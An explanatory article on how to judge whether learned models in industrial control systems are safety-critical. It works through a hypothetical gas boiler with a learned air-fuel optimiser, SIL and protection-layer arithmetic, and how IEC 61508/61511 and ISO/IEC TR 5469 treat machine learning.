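# Safety-critical status and governance of machine-learning models in operational technology

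## Industrial control systems and where learned models sit in them

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. Power grids, waterworks, boilers and production lines run on it, as do the heating and door locks of many large buildings. A fault in OT can injure people because the system's outputs move valves, motors and switches. It can also cause the loss of time, money or data that usually results from a fault in an office computer system.

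Engineers have traditionally written the rules that industrial control systems follow, and they can inspect those rules when something goes wrong. Plants now also use learned models, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. Some of these models only help planners schedule repairs, while others change how a furnace burns. Whether a model is safety-critical depends on what it can change in the plant and what other equipment would prevent an accident if its output were wrong.

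### Control loops and the equipment around them

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. As the US standards institute NIST describes it in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the value the process should hold, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a fan motor, carries out the command. The sensor then measures the resulting change, and the cycle repeats. In a steam boiler, a pressure sensor, a controller and a gas valve can form a control loop. When factory machines draw more steam, the pressure drops and the controller opens the valve.

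The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer. Many PLCs use a formula with three terms:

command = K₁ × (present error) + K₂ × (error accumulated over time) + K₃ × (rate at which the error is changing)

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller calculates its output from the error, which is the gap between setpoint and reading. An engineer tunes the controller's three constants and can work out by hand what it will do for any reading. This is rarely possible with a learned model.

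Loops can also nest, so that the output of an outer loop becomes the setpoint of an inner one. This makes it convenient to add a learned model, because engineers can put it in the outer loop and leave the existing controller to run the inner one.

Supervisory systems sit above the controllers. A distributed control system (DCS) coordinates the controllers of a single site, such as a refinery. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system does similar work for equipment spread over a wide area, such as pipelines. In one layout that NIST describes, a SCADA control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints as needed. Operators monitor and adjust the equipment on screens. A database called a data historian stores past readings, which are a common source of training data for learned models.

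### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, whose levels run from 0, the physical process, to 5, the company's business network. The US and Australian cyber agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, used the model in joint guidance from December 2025 to show where AI appears or could appear. Their examples are shown below alongside the equipment of a boiler house.

| Level | Equipment | In a boiler house | Typical learned models |
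|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Oxygen probe in the flue, gas valve, air fan | Usually none, but the readings become training data |
| 1: local control | PLCs and similar controllers | Controller that holds the steam pressure | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | The boiler operator's screen | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
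| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, historians | Archive of past readings | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Fuel purchasing, cost reports | Language models and AI agents that support business processes or analyse exported plant data |

For level 1, the agencies list maintaining a known safe state among the tasks that small models in some modern controllers already perform. This entry is surprising because that task is close to the work of a safety system.

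The boundaries between levels are loose. The agencies put a DCS at level 2, whereas *Embedding the MLOps Lifecycle into OT Reference Models* (Schindler, Binder and colleagues, 2025) puts it at level 1 of ISA-95, a closely related standard. In ISA-95, the time scale shrinks from months at level 4 to seconds or milliseconds at level 0. Schindler and colleagues had more difficulty placing machine-learning work on the levels. Training and installing a model could each happen almost anywhere from the shop floor to head office, so the levels did not determine who was responsible for what. A model that runs beside a boiler may also come from a supplier's computers outside the plant, which a diagram of the plant's levels may not show.

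### Basic control and safety systems

The basic control system consists of the controllers that keep a process at its normal operating values. Many hazardous plants also have a separate safety instrumented system (SIS), with its own sensors, logic and actuators. The SIS has the narrow purpose of bringing the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold.

Here, harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as unburnt gas in a furnace. A process is in a safe state when the hazard can no longer lead to harm, or is acceptably unlikely to. A boiler burner is in a safe state when its fuel valves are shut and its flame is out. Other processes have no such simple safe state. For example, a reactor that needs constant cooling becomes more dangerous when everything stops.

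A safety function is an action that prevents or limits harm by bringing a process to its safe state or keeping it there. Engineers grade how reliable each safety function must be on a scale of safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. A basic control system runs continuously, so many of its faults soon show up as a drifting temperature or a spoiled batch. A safety instrumented system (SIS), however, may go years without a demand, an event in which it must act, and a stuck valve can stay hidden until then unless someone tests it.

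Engineers therefore try to keep the safety instrumented system (SIS) separate from the basic control system. According to NIST, designers historically built the SIS as a stand-alone system with no connection to the rest of the controls, so that a failure of the basic control system could not disable it. Some modern products combine the two, occasionally in a single device from one vendor. The safety part must still meet IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for such systems. Combining them makes it easier to pass information from the safety side to the control side, but engineers must also show that one fault or one intruder cannot defeat both.

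### What a learned model consists of

A learned model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, of which there may be a dozen or many millions. Training software sets their values by repeatedly running the formula on recorded examples, measuring how far the results are from the right answers or from a stated goal, and adjusting the parameters to shrink the gap. For example, a model of boiler efficiency might be trained on two years of historian data to estimate how much fuel the boiler burns at a given steam load, air temperature and air-fuel ratio.

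Inference means running the trained model on new readings, normally with its parameters fixed. A model version is one set of parameters together with its code and settings. Retraining fits the parameters again on new data and so produces a new version, which can give a different answer to the same readings even if the code hasn't changed.

Training and inference often happen in different places. Schindler and colleagues place inference on devices close to the process when timing is strict, to avoid network delays. They place training higher up, on a site's own computing cluster or in the cloud, where there is enough computing power. They also say that OT engineers' habit of designing for stability and predictable behaviour conflicts with machine-learning teams' expectation of updating their models continually.

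### Four roles

A model's Purdue level is a poor guide to its power over the process. Its role is a better one.

In its mildest role, a model recommends an action, such as slightly reducing air flow, and an operator decides whether to take it. This protects the plant only to the extent that the operator has the time and knowledge to disagree. A model can also monitor readings and raise an alarm when they are unusual. Such a model does not change the process, but damage can still result if staff rely on it and it misses a problem. Staff also learn to ignore it if it often raises false alarms.

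In the third role, the model chooses setpoints and writes them to a conventional controller, which then moves the equipment. No person reviews each value. The controller may limit which setpoints it accepts, but it will follow a bad one that falls within those limits. Finally, a model can send its output straight to a valve or motor, with no conventional controller in between.

A plant can change a model's role without modifying the model. If an engineer sends the model's recommendations directly to the controller, a model that was advisory now determines setpoints. An operator who accepts every recommendation with a click makes nearly the same change but leaves no record of the new role.

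### How widely plants use learned models

The available statistics count companies that use AI, not models in each role, so a utility that uses AI to summarise customer letters counts the same as one that uses it to run a turbine. The statistics therefore give only an upper limit on the uses that matter most for safety. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, a summary by the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu, provides the most recent official figures. In 2025, 34% of electricity and utilities companies in the EU used at least one AI technology, compared with 20% of all businesses. The most common use across all businesses was text mining.

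OECD's *AI in manufacturing*, published in February 2026, gives figures more specific to production. It uses 2024 survey data on EU manufacturers with ten or more employees. About 10.6% of them used any AI, and only 2.8% used it to optimise production processes, though the latter share was higher in petroleum (10.7%) and pharmaceuticals (7.6%). The 2.8% includes predictive maintenance, quality control and robots, so the share that let a model set process conditions was probably smaller. The 2.8% figure has probably risen since, because AI use among all EU businesses rose from about 13% in 2024 to 20% in 2025.

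Industry sources describe much faster adoption than the official numbers show. In Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 decision-makers, 61% said that their organisations were deploying AI at scale in industrial operations. This result is compatible with the official numbers, but it covers only firms with revenue above $100 million and counts logistics and visual inspection as industrial operations. Cisco also sells industrial networks. Robert Lee, who heads the OT security company Dragos, made a more specific claim in September 2026. He wrote in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) that plants and grids are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop. Lee gave no figures and also has a product to sell. Learned models that act directly on the process are probably still uncommon, and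 their number is probably growing.

Most manufacturers that use AI get it from outside the company. In the OECD figures, about 6% of all manufacturers used off-the-shelf commercial products and 3% used systems that outside providers developed, while fewer than 2% built their own.

### A boiler with a learned optimiser

A food factory, for example, might have a gas-fired steam boiler with two controllers. One holds the steam pressure by adjusting the gas flow, and the other adjusts the air fan to keep a set ratio of air to gas. Once a minute, a learned optimiser uses the steam load, the air temperature and the oxygen content of the flue gas to choose a new setpoint for that ratio, which it writes to the air controller. The supplier collects the boiler's readings, retrains the model in the cloud on data from this and other customers' boilers, and installs each new version over the network.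 The factory's staff can see the version number but not the training data.

A separate burner protection system serves as the boiler's SIS. It has its own flame detector and switches for gas pressure, air flow, steam pressure and water level. If any of them trips, the system closes the fuel valves. The optimiser cannot send it commands or change its thresholds.

This factory is hypothetical, but the technology has precedents in power stations. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) described a learned combustion optimiser used in four large coal-fired plants in China. They trained a simulator of the combustion process on historical operating data, then used reinforcement learning, a method that searches for the actions with the best long-run results, to find a control strategy without experimenting on a live boiler. Trials in the real plants showed better combustion efficiency.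 The offline approach addresses the high cost of failed experiments, which the OECD lists as a problem for process optimisation in general. *Real-Time Boiler Control Optimization with Machine Learning* (2019) describes a different system, which combines a model that predicts the boiler's behaviour, an optimiser that searches for good settings, and a third part that compensates for errors. Its goals included high temperature and low oxygen content, both evenly distributed.

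Aiming for low oxygen saves fuel but also creates the danger. Methane, the main part of natural gas, burns as CH₄ + 2 O₂ → CO₂ + 2 H₂O. Air is about 21% oxygen, so each cubic metre of gas needs roughly 9.5 cubic metres of air. Real burners need more because gas and air never mix perfectly. The dry flue gas contains about 3% oxygen with 15% extra air, and about 1% with 5% extra air. The extra air carries heat out through the chimney, which wastes fuel. The optimiser saves fuel by reducing the extra air, but each reduction brings the flame closer to running short of oxygen.

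Three accidents matter for this boiler, and the optimiser relates differently to each. It is least connected to overpressure. Steam pressure rises dangerously when the burner supplies more heat than the factory draws off and the pressure controller, the high-pressure switch and the mechanical relief valve all fail to correct it. The optimiser has little influence on this because it sets the ratio of air to gas, not the amount of gas. A later version that also controlled the gas flow would have a great deal of influence.

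An explosion needs unburnt fuel, air and an ignition source in the furnace or flue at the same time. The optimiser could help cause one by making the air flow far too high or far too low. Too much air can blow the flame out while gas continues to flow. The flame detector should then close the fuel valves within seconds, so an explosion by this route normally requires a second failure, in the detector or the valves. Too little air leaves unburnt gas in the furnace even though the flame is still alight, and this gas can ignite if air suddenly returns.

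Carbon monoxide is the hazard that requires the fewest failures. If the air-to-fuel ratio falls too low, some of the fuel burns incompletely and forms carbon monoxide. A faulty model version could cause this, as could a sound one given a misleading input. For example, air that leaks into the flue ahead of the oxygen probe raises the reading, and the optimiser responds by cutting the air further. The carbon monoxide reaches people if the flue is blocked or the boiler casing leaks. The flame keeps burning, the fuel gas and steam pressures stay normal, and the air flow may remain above the level at which its switch trips. In that case, the burner protection system will not close the fuel valves unless the designers have added a trip for carbon monoxide or low oxygen.

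## What makes a component safety-critical

A component is safety-critical in a given plant if the plant relies on it to prevent or limit harm (the purpose test), or if its failure could cause harm or contribute substantially to it (the consequence test). The boiler's flame detector meets the purpose test because engineers installed it to prevent or limit harm. The food factory bought its optimiser to save gas, so the optimiser doesn't meet that test. It can still meet the consequence test, because a badly chosen air-fuel ratio can produce carbon monoxide without tripping the burner protection system.

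Published definitions differ in which tests they include. British law for offshore oil and gas, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, includes both tests and lists computer programmes among the things that can qualify. AIChE, the chemical engineers' institute, also includes both in its glossary entry for critical equipment. The IADC Lexicon, a drilling industry glossary, gives two definitions in its entry *Safety Critical Element*. The one from an international standard on wells includes both tests, but the one from an American practice for offshore facilities includes only the consequence test. Read literally, the American definition excludes a fire-water pump, because the pump's failure does not start an accident.

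The choice of test matters because, according to IEEE's *Safety Critical*, safety-critical status determines which standards apply to a function, how much testing it needs and how independent the verification must be. A factory that used only the purpose test could update its optimiser with as little checking as it gives its office software.

### Safety-related, mission-critical and other neighbouring terms

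*Safety-Related vs. Safety-Critical*, an explainer from the training provider tudoor academy, uses the standards to separate two terms that people often treat as differing only in degree. In IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, a safety-related system is one that engineers have designated to carry out safety functions with the necessary reliability. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that an optimiser with no designated safety function is not safety-related under IEC 61508, even though it could hurt someone. The explainer reserves "safety-critical" for the overall system whose failure could cause severe harm, so a boiler is safety-critical and its burner protection system is safety-related. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, does not use "safety-critical" at all, and it defines a "safety-related element" as anything that could contribute to achieving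 or violating a safety goal.

A component is mission-critical if its failure stops an organisation from doing its work. If a factory's boiler shuts down, the factory loses its steam and perhaps a day's production, but the burner endangers nobody. Mission and safety can conflict because an unnecessary shutdown is expensive, while failing to shut down when necessary may be fatal.

A component is security-critical if an attacker who controlled it could get into the system or past its defences. The supplier's update server is an example. It is far from any gas pipe and affects safety only through what it can change at the boiler.

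Governments designate whole services, such as electricity or water supply, as critical infrastructure because society depends on them. This status is a poor guide to whether an individual component is safety-critical. A water company's billing model is part of critical infrastructure but cannot injure anyone. A boiler in a small laundry can explode, although no government would designate the laundry as critical infrastructure.

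### Functional safety and layers of protection

Functional safety is the part of a plant's overall safety that depends on its safety instrumented system (SIS) and other protective measures working correctly. IEC 61511 applies the general approach of IEC 61508 to process plants. IEC published the first part of IEC 61511 as *Functional Safety* (2003) and revised it in 2016. Boilers also have their own product standards, but the arithmetic is the same.

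Engineers first estimate how often a hazardous event would happen without protection and compare this with the frequency that the company or the law will tolerate. The ratio between the two is the risk reduction that the plant needs. Engineers divide it among protection layers, which are independent mechanisms that each reduce the risk. They usually draw the layers as an onion with the process at its centre. The basic control system and the operators who supervise it surround the process. The next layers prevent an accident, and include relief valves, alarms that an operator must answer, and the safety instrumented system (SIS). Layers further out limit the damage, for example with water sprays, and the outermost layers are the emergency services of the plant and the community.

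Layer of protection analysis puts numbers on this picture. Wincek, in *Is all Safety-Critical Equipment Critical to Safety?*, worked through a chemical reactor that could burst if an operator lets it overheat:

| Step | Value | Running frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Operator fails to control the temperature | 0.1 a year | 0.1 |
| A heat-producing reaction is under way at the time | 0.1 | 0.01 |
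| Emergency cooling fails | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| SIS fails to shut off the chemical feeds | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Bursting disc fails to relieve the pressure | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The reactor also had three alarms, but Wincek gave them no credit because all three relied on the operator whose inattention had started the event. The multiplication is valid only if each layer fails independently of the others and of the initial error.

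### Failure on demand and the four SIL bands

Each protective factor in such a table is a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a protection layer fails when needed. The inverse of the PFD is the risk reduction factor, so a layer with a PFD of 0.01 reduces the risk by a factor of 100.

A simple model shows where a PFD comes from. Suppose that hidden faults disable the boiler's flame-failure shutdown at a rate λ of 0.01 a year, and that technicians test it every T = 1 year, find any fault and repair it at once. A fault can arise at any time between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The average PFD is then about

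λ × T / 2 = 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005

This calculation suits a function that works in demand mode, meaning that it waits for something else to go wrong. A function in continuous mode holds the process safe all the time, so its own failure creates a hazard with no second failure needed. For such a function, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61511 grades both kinds in four safety integrity levels (SILs):

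| SIL | Demand mode: average PFD | Risk reduction factor | Continuous mode: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The flame-failure shutdown, at 0.005, falls in the SIL 2 band. Single SIL 4 functions are rare in the process industries, and the 2003 edition tells designers to avoid them where reasonably possible, because that level of reliability is hard to maintain over a plant's life.

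The 2003 edition suggests using the continuous-mode figures when demands come more often than about once a year, because multiplying demand rate by PFD overstates the risk when demands are frequent. If the boiler lost its flame 50 times a year, the product would be 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 hazardous events a year. But the shutdown function breaks only 0.01 times a year, and the first demand after each fault would reveal it, so the true figure cannot be much above 0.01. Functions that face frequent demands fit neither description neatly. The draft third edition of IEC 61508's definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), has separate entries for low demand, high demand and continuous demand, and introduces definitions for AI.

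The PFD calculation covers random hardware faults, such as wear in a valve. Under IEC 61511, a systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the specification or a procedure, and it recurs until someone removes that cause. According to the standard's notes, engineers usually cannot quantify such failures statistically. A learned model's errors are mostly systematic, so a failure rate for a model version estimates how often the plant will enter conditions that the model handles badly.

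### How much credit a basic control system can have

A basic control system often prevents accidents, and plants naturally want to count this in their calculations. IEC 61511 limits them in two ways.

Unless engineers have built a control system to IEC 61511, they may not assume that it fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁵ times per hour. This is 0.088 times a year, which most companies round to 0.1, or once in ten years. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and sits on the US committee for the standard, said on the consultancy's podcast that people complain about this rule in every risk study. He agreed that the figure is very pessimistic for hardware, since it implies that a plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year. The justification was partly human error and loose change control. Staff can often alter an ordinary control loop without going through management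 of change, the formal review that a plant must complete before altering equipment, software or procedures. The figure is also the upper limit of the failure rate for SIL 1 in continuous mode, so a company that claims better performance is claiming that its controller is safety-critical and must build it accordingly.

The other limit is on how much protection a control system can be credited with. In the 2003 edition, a control system that does not meet the standard must have a risk reduction factor below 10 when it serves as a protection layer. The 2016 edition, which Marszal went through on the Kenexis podcast in 2025, allows a factor of up to 10, which is a PFD of 0.1. It also lets the plant credit at most one protection layer in a control system if that system's failure starts the accident scenario, and at most two if something else starts it, such as a failed pump. Marszal's example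 was a fired heater whose flow controller fails. The plant could take credit for a high-temperature alarm or for an automatic cut to minimum flame, but not for both. A backup controller on hot standby does not add another layer, because it shares parts with the main one and takes over only if the system detects the fault.

An optimiser that writes setpoints is part of the basic control system, because it takes readings and produces outputs that keep the process running as intended. If the supplier adds an output check and says it blocks 99 of every 100 dangerous setpoints, the factory could credit the check with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, unless the supplier built it to the safety standards. The factory should probably credit no risk reduction if the check and the optimiser run on the same computer, since one fault could disable both.

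These limits were written for control loops that seldom change. They stop a plant from assuming that a control system fails less often than 0.1 times a year, but they don't guarantee that it won't fail more often. Marszal pointed out that companies take the 0.1 from a general corporate standard without examining each loop. If a loop's model changes every month, the plant needs evidence for that figure.

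### The boiler calculation

Each time too much air blows out the boiler's flame, the burner protection system faces a demand. For the explosion that could follow,

hazard frequency = demand rate × PFD

Suppose that all causes together put out the flame in this way 0.1 times a year, and that the factory tolerates a hazard frequency of 0.001 a year. With a PFD of 0.005, the result is

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year

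This is one event in 2,000 years, half of what the factory tolerates. The supplier then installs a new optimiser version that saves more gas on average but raises the air too sharply when the steam load drops. Demands rise to 0.5 a year:

0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 a year

This is one event in 400 years, which is 2.5 times the rate the factory's target allows. The protection system's valves, test records and place in the SIL 2 band are unchanged, so an inspection of it would find nothing wrong. The target allowed at most 0.001 / 0.005 = 0.2 demands a year, so a doubling of the demand rate by the optimiser was enough to use up the margin.

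The factory would probably not notice soon. If demands arrive at random, the worse version has a 61% chance of causing none in its first year, compared with 90% for the old one. If the factory did find out, it could return to the old version or improve the protection to a PFD of 0.002. Under the simple model above, that improvement would mean testing the shutdown function a little more often than every five months.

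The burner protection system has no trip for the carbon monoxide hazard. Suppose that the optimiser starves the flame of air for a dangerous length of time once in ten years, and that a leaking casing or blocked flue lets the gas reach people on 5% of those occasions. The gas would then reach people 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 times a year, five times the same target. To meet the target without any protection, the optimiser could fail only 0.02 times a year, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. That rate is in the SIL 1 band for continuous mode, and the factory may not assume a rate that low for an ordinary control system. The factory could build the air-ratio control to SIL 1, but that would be very hard with a learned model that the supplier keeps changing. Adding an independent carbon monoxide trip would be much easier, since even one that worked four times in five would be enough.

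### Why status belongs to a function in a given plant

The two boiler hazards involve one model with one set of parameters, yet the plant depends on it far more for one hazard than for the other. The difference between two plants can be just as large. The argument that safety-critical status belongs to a function in a given plant, and not to a model, has three premises:

1. A component is safety-critical only because of the harm that it prevents or could cause.
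2. Whether an error leads to harm depends on the equipment that the output reaches, the people nearby and the remaining protection.
3. These conditions can differ between sites that run the same model version.

The first premise restates the definition. The calculations above support the second, since adding a carbon monoxide trip would change the result even if the optimiser stayed the same. The third holds if, for example, the supplier sends the same model file to a factory with an outdoor boiler and a carbon monoxide trip, and to a bakery with the same boiler in its cellar and no trip. An error that starves the flame of air would cause a shutdown at the factory and could kill people at the bakery. The model is therefore safety-critical for this hazard at the bakery and much less so, perhaps not at all, at the factory.

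The standards assign integrity levels in the same way. Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* explains, with extracts from IEC guidance, that a SIL is a property of a safety function, not of a system or any part of one. Omron's *How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change* adds that IEC 61508 does not specify which safety functions an application needs or how reliable they must be, so someone has to work this out for each plant.

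*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes NASA flight experiments in the early 2000s with a modified F-15 fighter. A neural network adjusted the commands to the control surfaces so that the pilot could keep flying normally after some of those surfaces stopped working. An aircraft in the air cannot be made safe by switching everything off, so the network's control function would be critical on every flight. The same network would be harmless in a ground simulator, so its status still depends on the conditions in the second premise. The status looks fixed because those conditions are the same on every flight.

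**Certified components.** The "SIL 2" label that manufacturers put on valves and sensors is shorthand for the product's capability for use in a SIL 2 application, according to the engineering users' association EEMUA. Engineers must still analyse the complete loop, from sensor to valve, before they know the SIL of the function. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* explains that a subsystem's capability limits the SIL that anyone can claim for a function that uses it. Defects, like capability, come with the product, so a flaw in one model version reaches every customer who installs it.

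A supplier that retrains one model for hundreds of boilers doesn't know which of them are in cellars. If a model's safety-critical status depends on the site, the supplier cannot tell how carefully to test a new version. IEC 61511 does not solve this problem, because it leaves the division of responsibilities to safety planning and national rules. The supplier could test every version for the most dangerous site it serves, or state the protection it assumes and refuse to install the model where that protection is missing. Either way, the supplier needs information that only the sites have.

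Almost any valve, sensor or display could contribute to some accident, so the consequence test could include the whole plant. Wincek, who worked for the chemical company Croda, warned that long lists cause plants to fall behind on testing. Staff also get used to running the plant without "critical" equipment, and the label loses its meaning. Wincek proposed listing only the protection layers counted in a layer of protection analysis and equipment whose failure could start an accident, such as a nitrogen regulator that can overpressurise a tank.

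The boiler's optimiser would stay on this shorter list because it can start an accident. Operators can also use the calculation to judge how critical the optimiser is, by working out how far the demand rate could rise before the plant misses its target. At present, the rate could double. If the protection system had a PFD of 0.0005, the plant could tolerate two demands a year, and operators would probably notice so many shutdowns before the risk became unacceptable. They have to repeat the calculation when the model changes, because the existing list is based on the previous version.

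A learned model can do exactly what its training rewarded and still be dangerous. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the model's specification. IEC 61511 defines a failure as the loss of the ability to perform a required function, and a specification may define that function partly by what the component must not do. If the optimiser's specification forbids air-fuel ratios that leave fuel unburnt, choosing such a ratio is a failure even when the software runs perfectly. If the specification only tells the optimiser to minimise gas use, the same choice is not a failure, and a strict reading of the consequence test doesn't cover it. It is better to read "failure" in that test as any output that the plant cannot safely accept.

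### Three difficult cases

Suppose the optimiser only displays a recommended air setpoint, and the operator enters it by hand. If the operator accepts every recommendation, the model in effect chooses the setpoints, even though the operator is nominally a check on it. It then meets the consequence test in the same way as the automatic version. Wincek's three alarms are a close parallel, because a person whose mistake is part of the accident cannot also count as protection against it. Where a human action is part of a SIS, IEC 61511 requires engineers to specify how reliable that action must be and to include it in the calculation. Doing the same would help here. A log with no rejected recommendations does not show whether operators would refuse a bad one, since the recommendations may all have been good. The factory would learn more by showing operators some deliberately bad recommendations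 in a training simulator and counting how many they refuse.

A factory might replace a technician's daily check for leaks in the boiler casing with an anomaly-detection model that monitors temperature and pressure readings. The model meets the purpose test because it has taken over a task that protected people, even though it cannot move a valve and does not cause the leaks it misses. If the technician found nine in ten leaks before they became dangerous and the model finds seven in ten, the share of missed leaks rises from 10% to 30%, which triples the risk from leaks. The technician may also have noticed a blocked flue or a smell of gas, which nobody trained the model to detect. If the factory had kept the daily check and added the model to it, the same model would not have been safety-critical, because a missed alarm would have left the plant no worse off than before, as long as the technician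 looked just as carefully.

**An optimiser may share a sensor with the protection system.** Suppose the factory adds a low-oxygen trip to guard against carbon monoxide, and saves money by connecting it to the flue-gas probe that the optimiser already uses. If air then leaks into the flue ahead of the probe, the false reading that makes the optimiser cut the air also keeps the trip from acting. If such leaks occur 0.05 times a year and the trip's probability of failure on demand is 0.005, multiplying the two gives 0.00025 dangerous mixtures a year. The true figure is close to 0.05, 200 times higher, because the leak that creates the need for the trip also disables it.

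IEC 61511 forbids sharing a device whose failure would both upset the control system and disable the safety function, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable. The probe is safety-critical by purpose because the trip depends on it. The optimiser is critical by consequence because, when this fault occurs, no working protection would prevent its output from harming people in the boiler house. A second oxygen probe in the same part of the flue would not help much, since the leak would distort both readings. A carbon monoxide sensor would detect the poisonous gas directly, although the leaking air would lower its reading slightly.

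## How engineering standards classify machine learning in safety functions

A company that wants to build the boiler's air-ratio control to SIL 1 can consult part 3 of IEC 61508 for software development techniques. It has a table for each stage of development and grades each technique separately at each SIL. The table for software architecture includes "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The current edition, from 2010, makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

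This entry covers AI that forecasts or corrects faults in a running system, not models that do other jobs, such as recognising a flame. A developer may still use a "not recommended" technique after recording the reasons and getting an assessor to agree. Engineers sometimes misread the entry as a ban on learned models, but the way the rest of the standard works is a greater obstacle to them.

### Software without a specification

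Under IEC 61508, developers justify a software integrity level by following the required techniques. They do not have to measure how often the software fails, because engineers usually cannot quantify systematic failures. Many of the techniques start from a written specification. Developers trace each safety requirement forward to the design and tests, and reviewers trace it back to the hazard that made it necessary.

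The main analysis of how this fails for learned models is ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. India has adopted the same text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to TR 5469, the choice of training data and the error measure that training is meant to reduce take the place of the specification. The boiler optimiser has no line that sets a minimum air flow at low steam load, so a reviewer has nothing to trace to a test.

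Fixes also interfere with each other. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually design the protection against each hazard so that they can test it separately. But if the supplier adds training examples to stop the optimiser from giving the flame too little air, those examples can also change how the optimiser behaves when the load drops suddenly.

Testing is also much less informative for machine learning. The structure of ordinary code roughly follows the structure of the problem, so running every branch tests something meaningful. A simple neural network puts every reading through the same multiplications and additions, so one test can run all the code and still provide almost no evidence about how the network will handle the next reading.

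These problems affect the model's parameters much more than the software around them. In an annex, TR 5469 assesses each technique in IEC 61508-3 and concludes that most, including error-detecting codes and configuration management, still apply to the surrounding software. Coding standards work for the mathematical libraries but hardly at all for the model. The annex also contrasts TensorFlow, a common training tool that has no safety certificate, with TensorRT, a certified tool that converts a trained model into a program. Such a certificate gives confidence in the conversion but is not evidence that the model itself is good.

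### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI along two axes. The first, the usage level, describes how close the AI is to a safety function:

| Usage level | Place of the AI | Example in a boiler house |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-related system, where it can make the system's decisions automatically | A camera model that closes the fuel valves when the flame goes out |
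| A2 | Inside a safety-related system, but unable to make its decisions | A model that detects dirt on a conventional flame detector |
| B1 | Only in the development of a safety-related system whose function can decide automatically | A model that engineers use to choose a trip threshold |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A model that engineers use to set an alarm that an operator must answer |
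| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The optimiser, which can change how often the flame goes out |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model that forecasts the monthly gas bill |

The second axis, the technology class, describes how far existing safety standards can handle the technology. They are sufficient for class I. For class II they cover part of the work, and developers can find additional methods for the rest. For class III they do not work, and nobody knows of an adequate substitute.

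A component that uses machine learning can still be in class I. A simple linear formula can be in class I if an engineer sets its parameters by hand, and so can a model whose parameters come from data if engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. Parts of one product can also be in different classes. For example, the libraries that run a neural network may be in class I while the trained network is in class II or III.

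The two axes combine as follows:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing safety standards | Apply their risk-reduction concepts, plus further requirements suited to the use | No adequate method known in January 2024 |
| D | Apply existing safety standards | Apply existing safety standards | Apply existing safety standards |

At levels A1 to C, the model may learn only offline, during development. Level D also allows a model to keep learning in use. The supplier's cloud retraining fits the offline rule only if the supplier treats each new version as new development work. TR 5469 similarly distinguishes a robot that adjusts its own parameters as it works from regular updates that go through a managed process.

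The class II column gives limited guidance because the original table uses the same phrase, "appropriate set of requirements", for all five levels from A1 to C and doesn't mention SILs. A developer can learn from it that a camera controlling the fuel valves needs additional evidence, but not how much more than the optimiser needs. The boundary between class II and class III is also a matter of judgement, because it depends on whether adequate methods exist, and a supplier has an obvious interest in deciding that they do.

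### What class II asks of a developer

For class II, TR 5469 divides AI system development into three stages: collecting data, deriving knowledge from the data (which includes training), and producing outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, find methods that support those properties, and set criteria for accepting the results. They then combine the criteria into an argument that the remaining risk is tolerable, judged as it would be for any other technology.

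Suppose a supplier wants to replace the boiler's conventional flame detector with a camera and a neural network. The supplier would begin with the hazard analysis, which might identify a lost flame, a flame burning away from the burner, and hot brickwork that glows after the flame has gone out. TR 5469 has four criteria for the data:

- Every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis has matching data. A data set with no glowing brickwork would fail here.
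- The test data include all reasonable variations of each scenario, such as a dirty window or a low firing rate.
- There are enough examples, and they are diverse enough, to cover the states that the trained system can be in.
- Results stay stable when an input changes in a way that a person would consider irrelevant, such as a slight shift of the camera.

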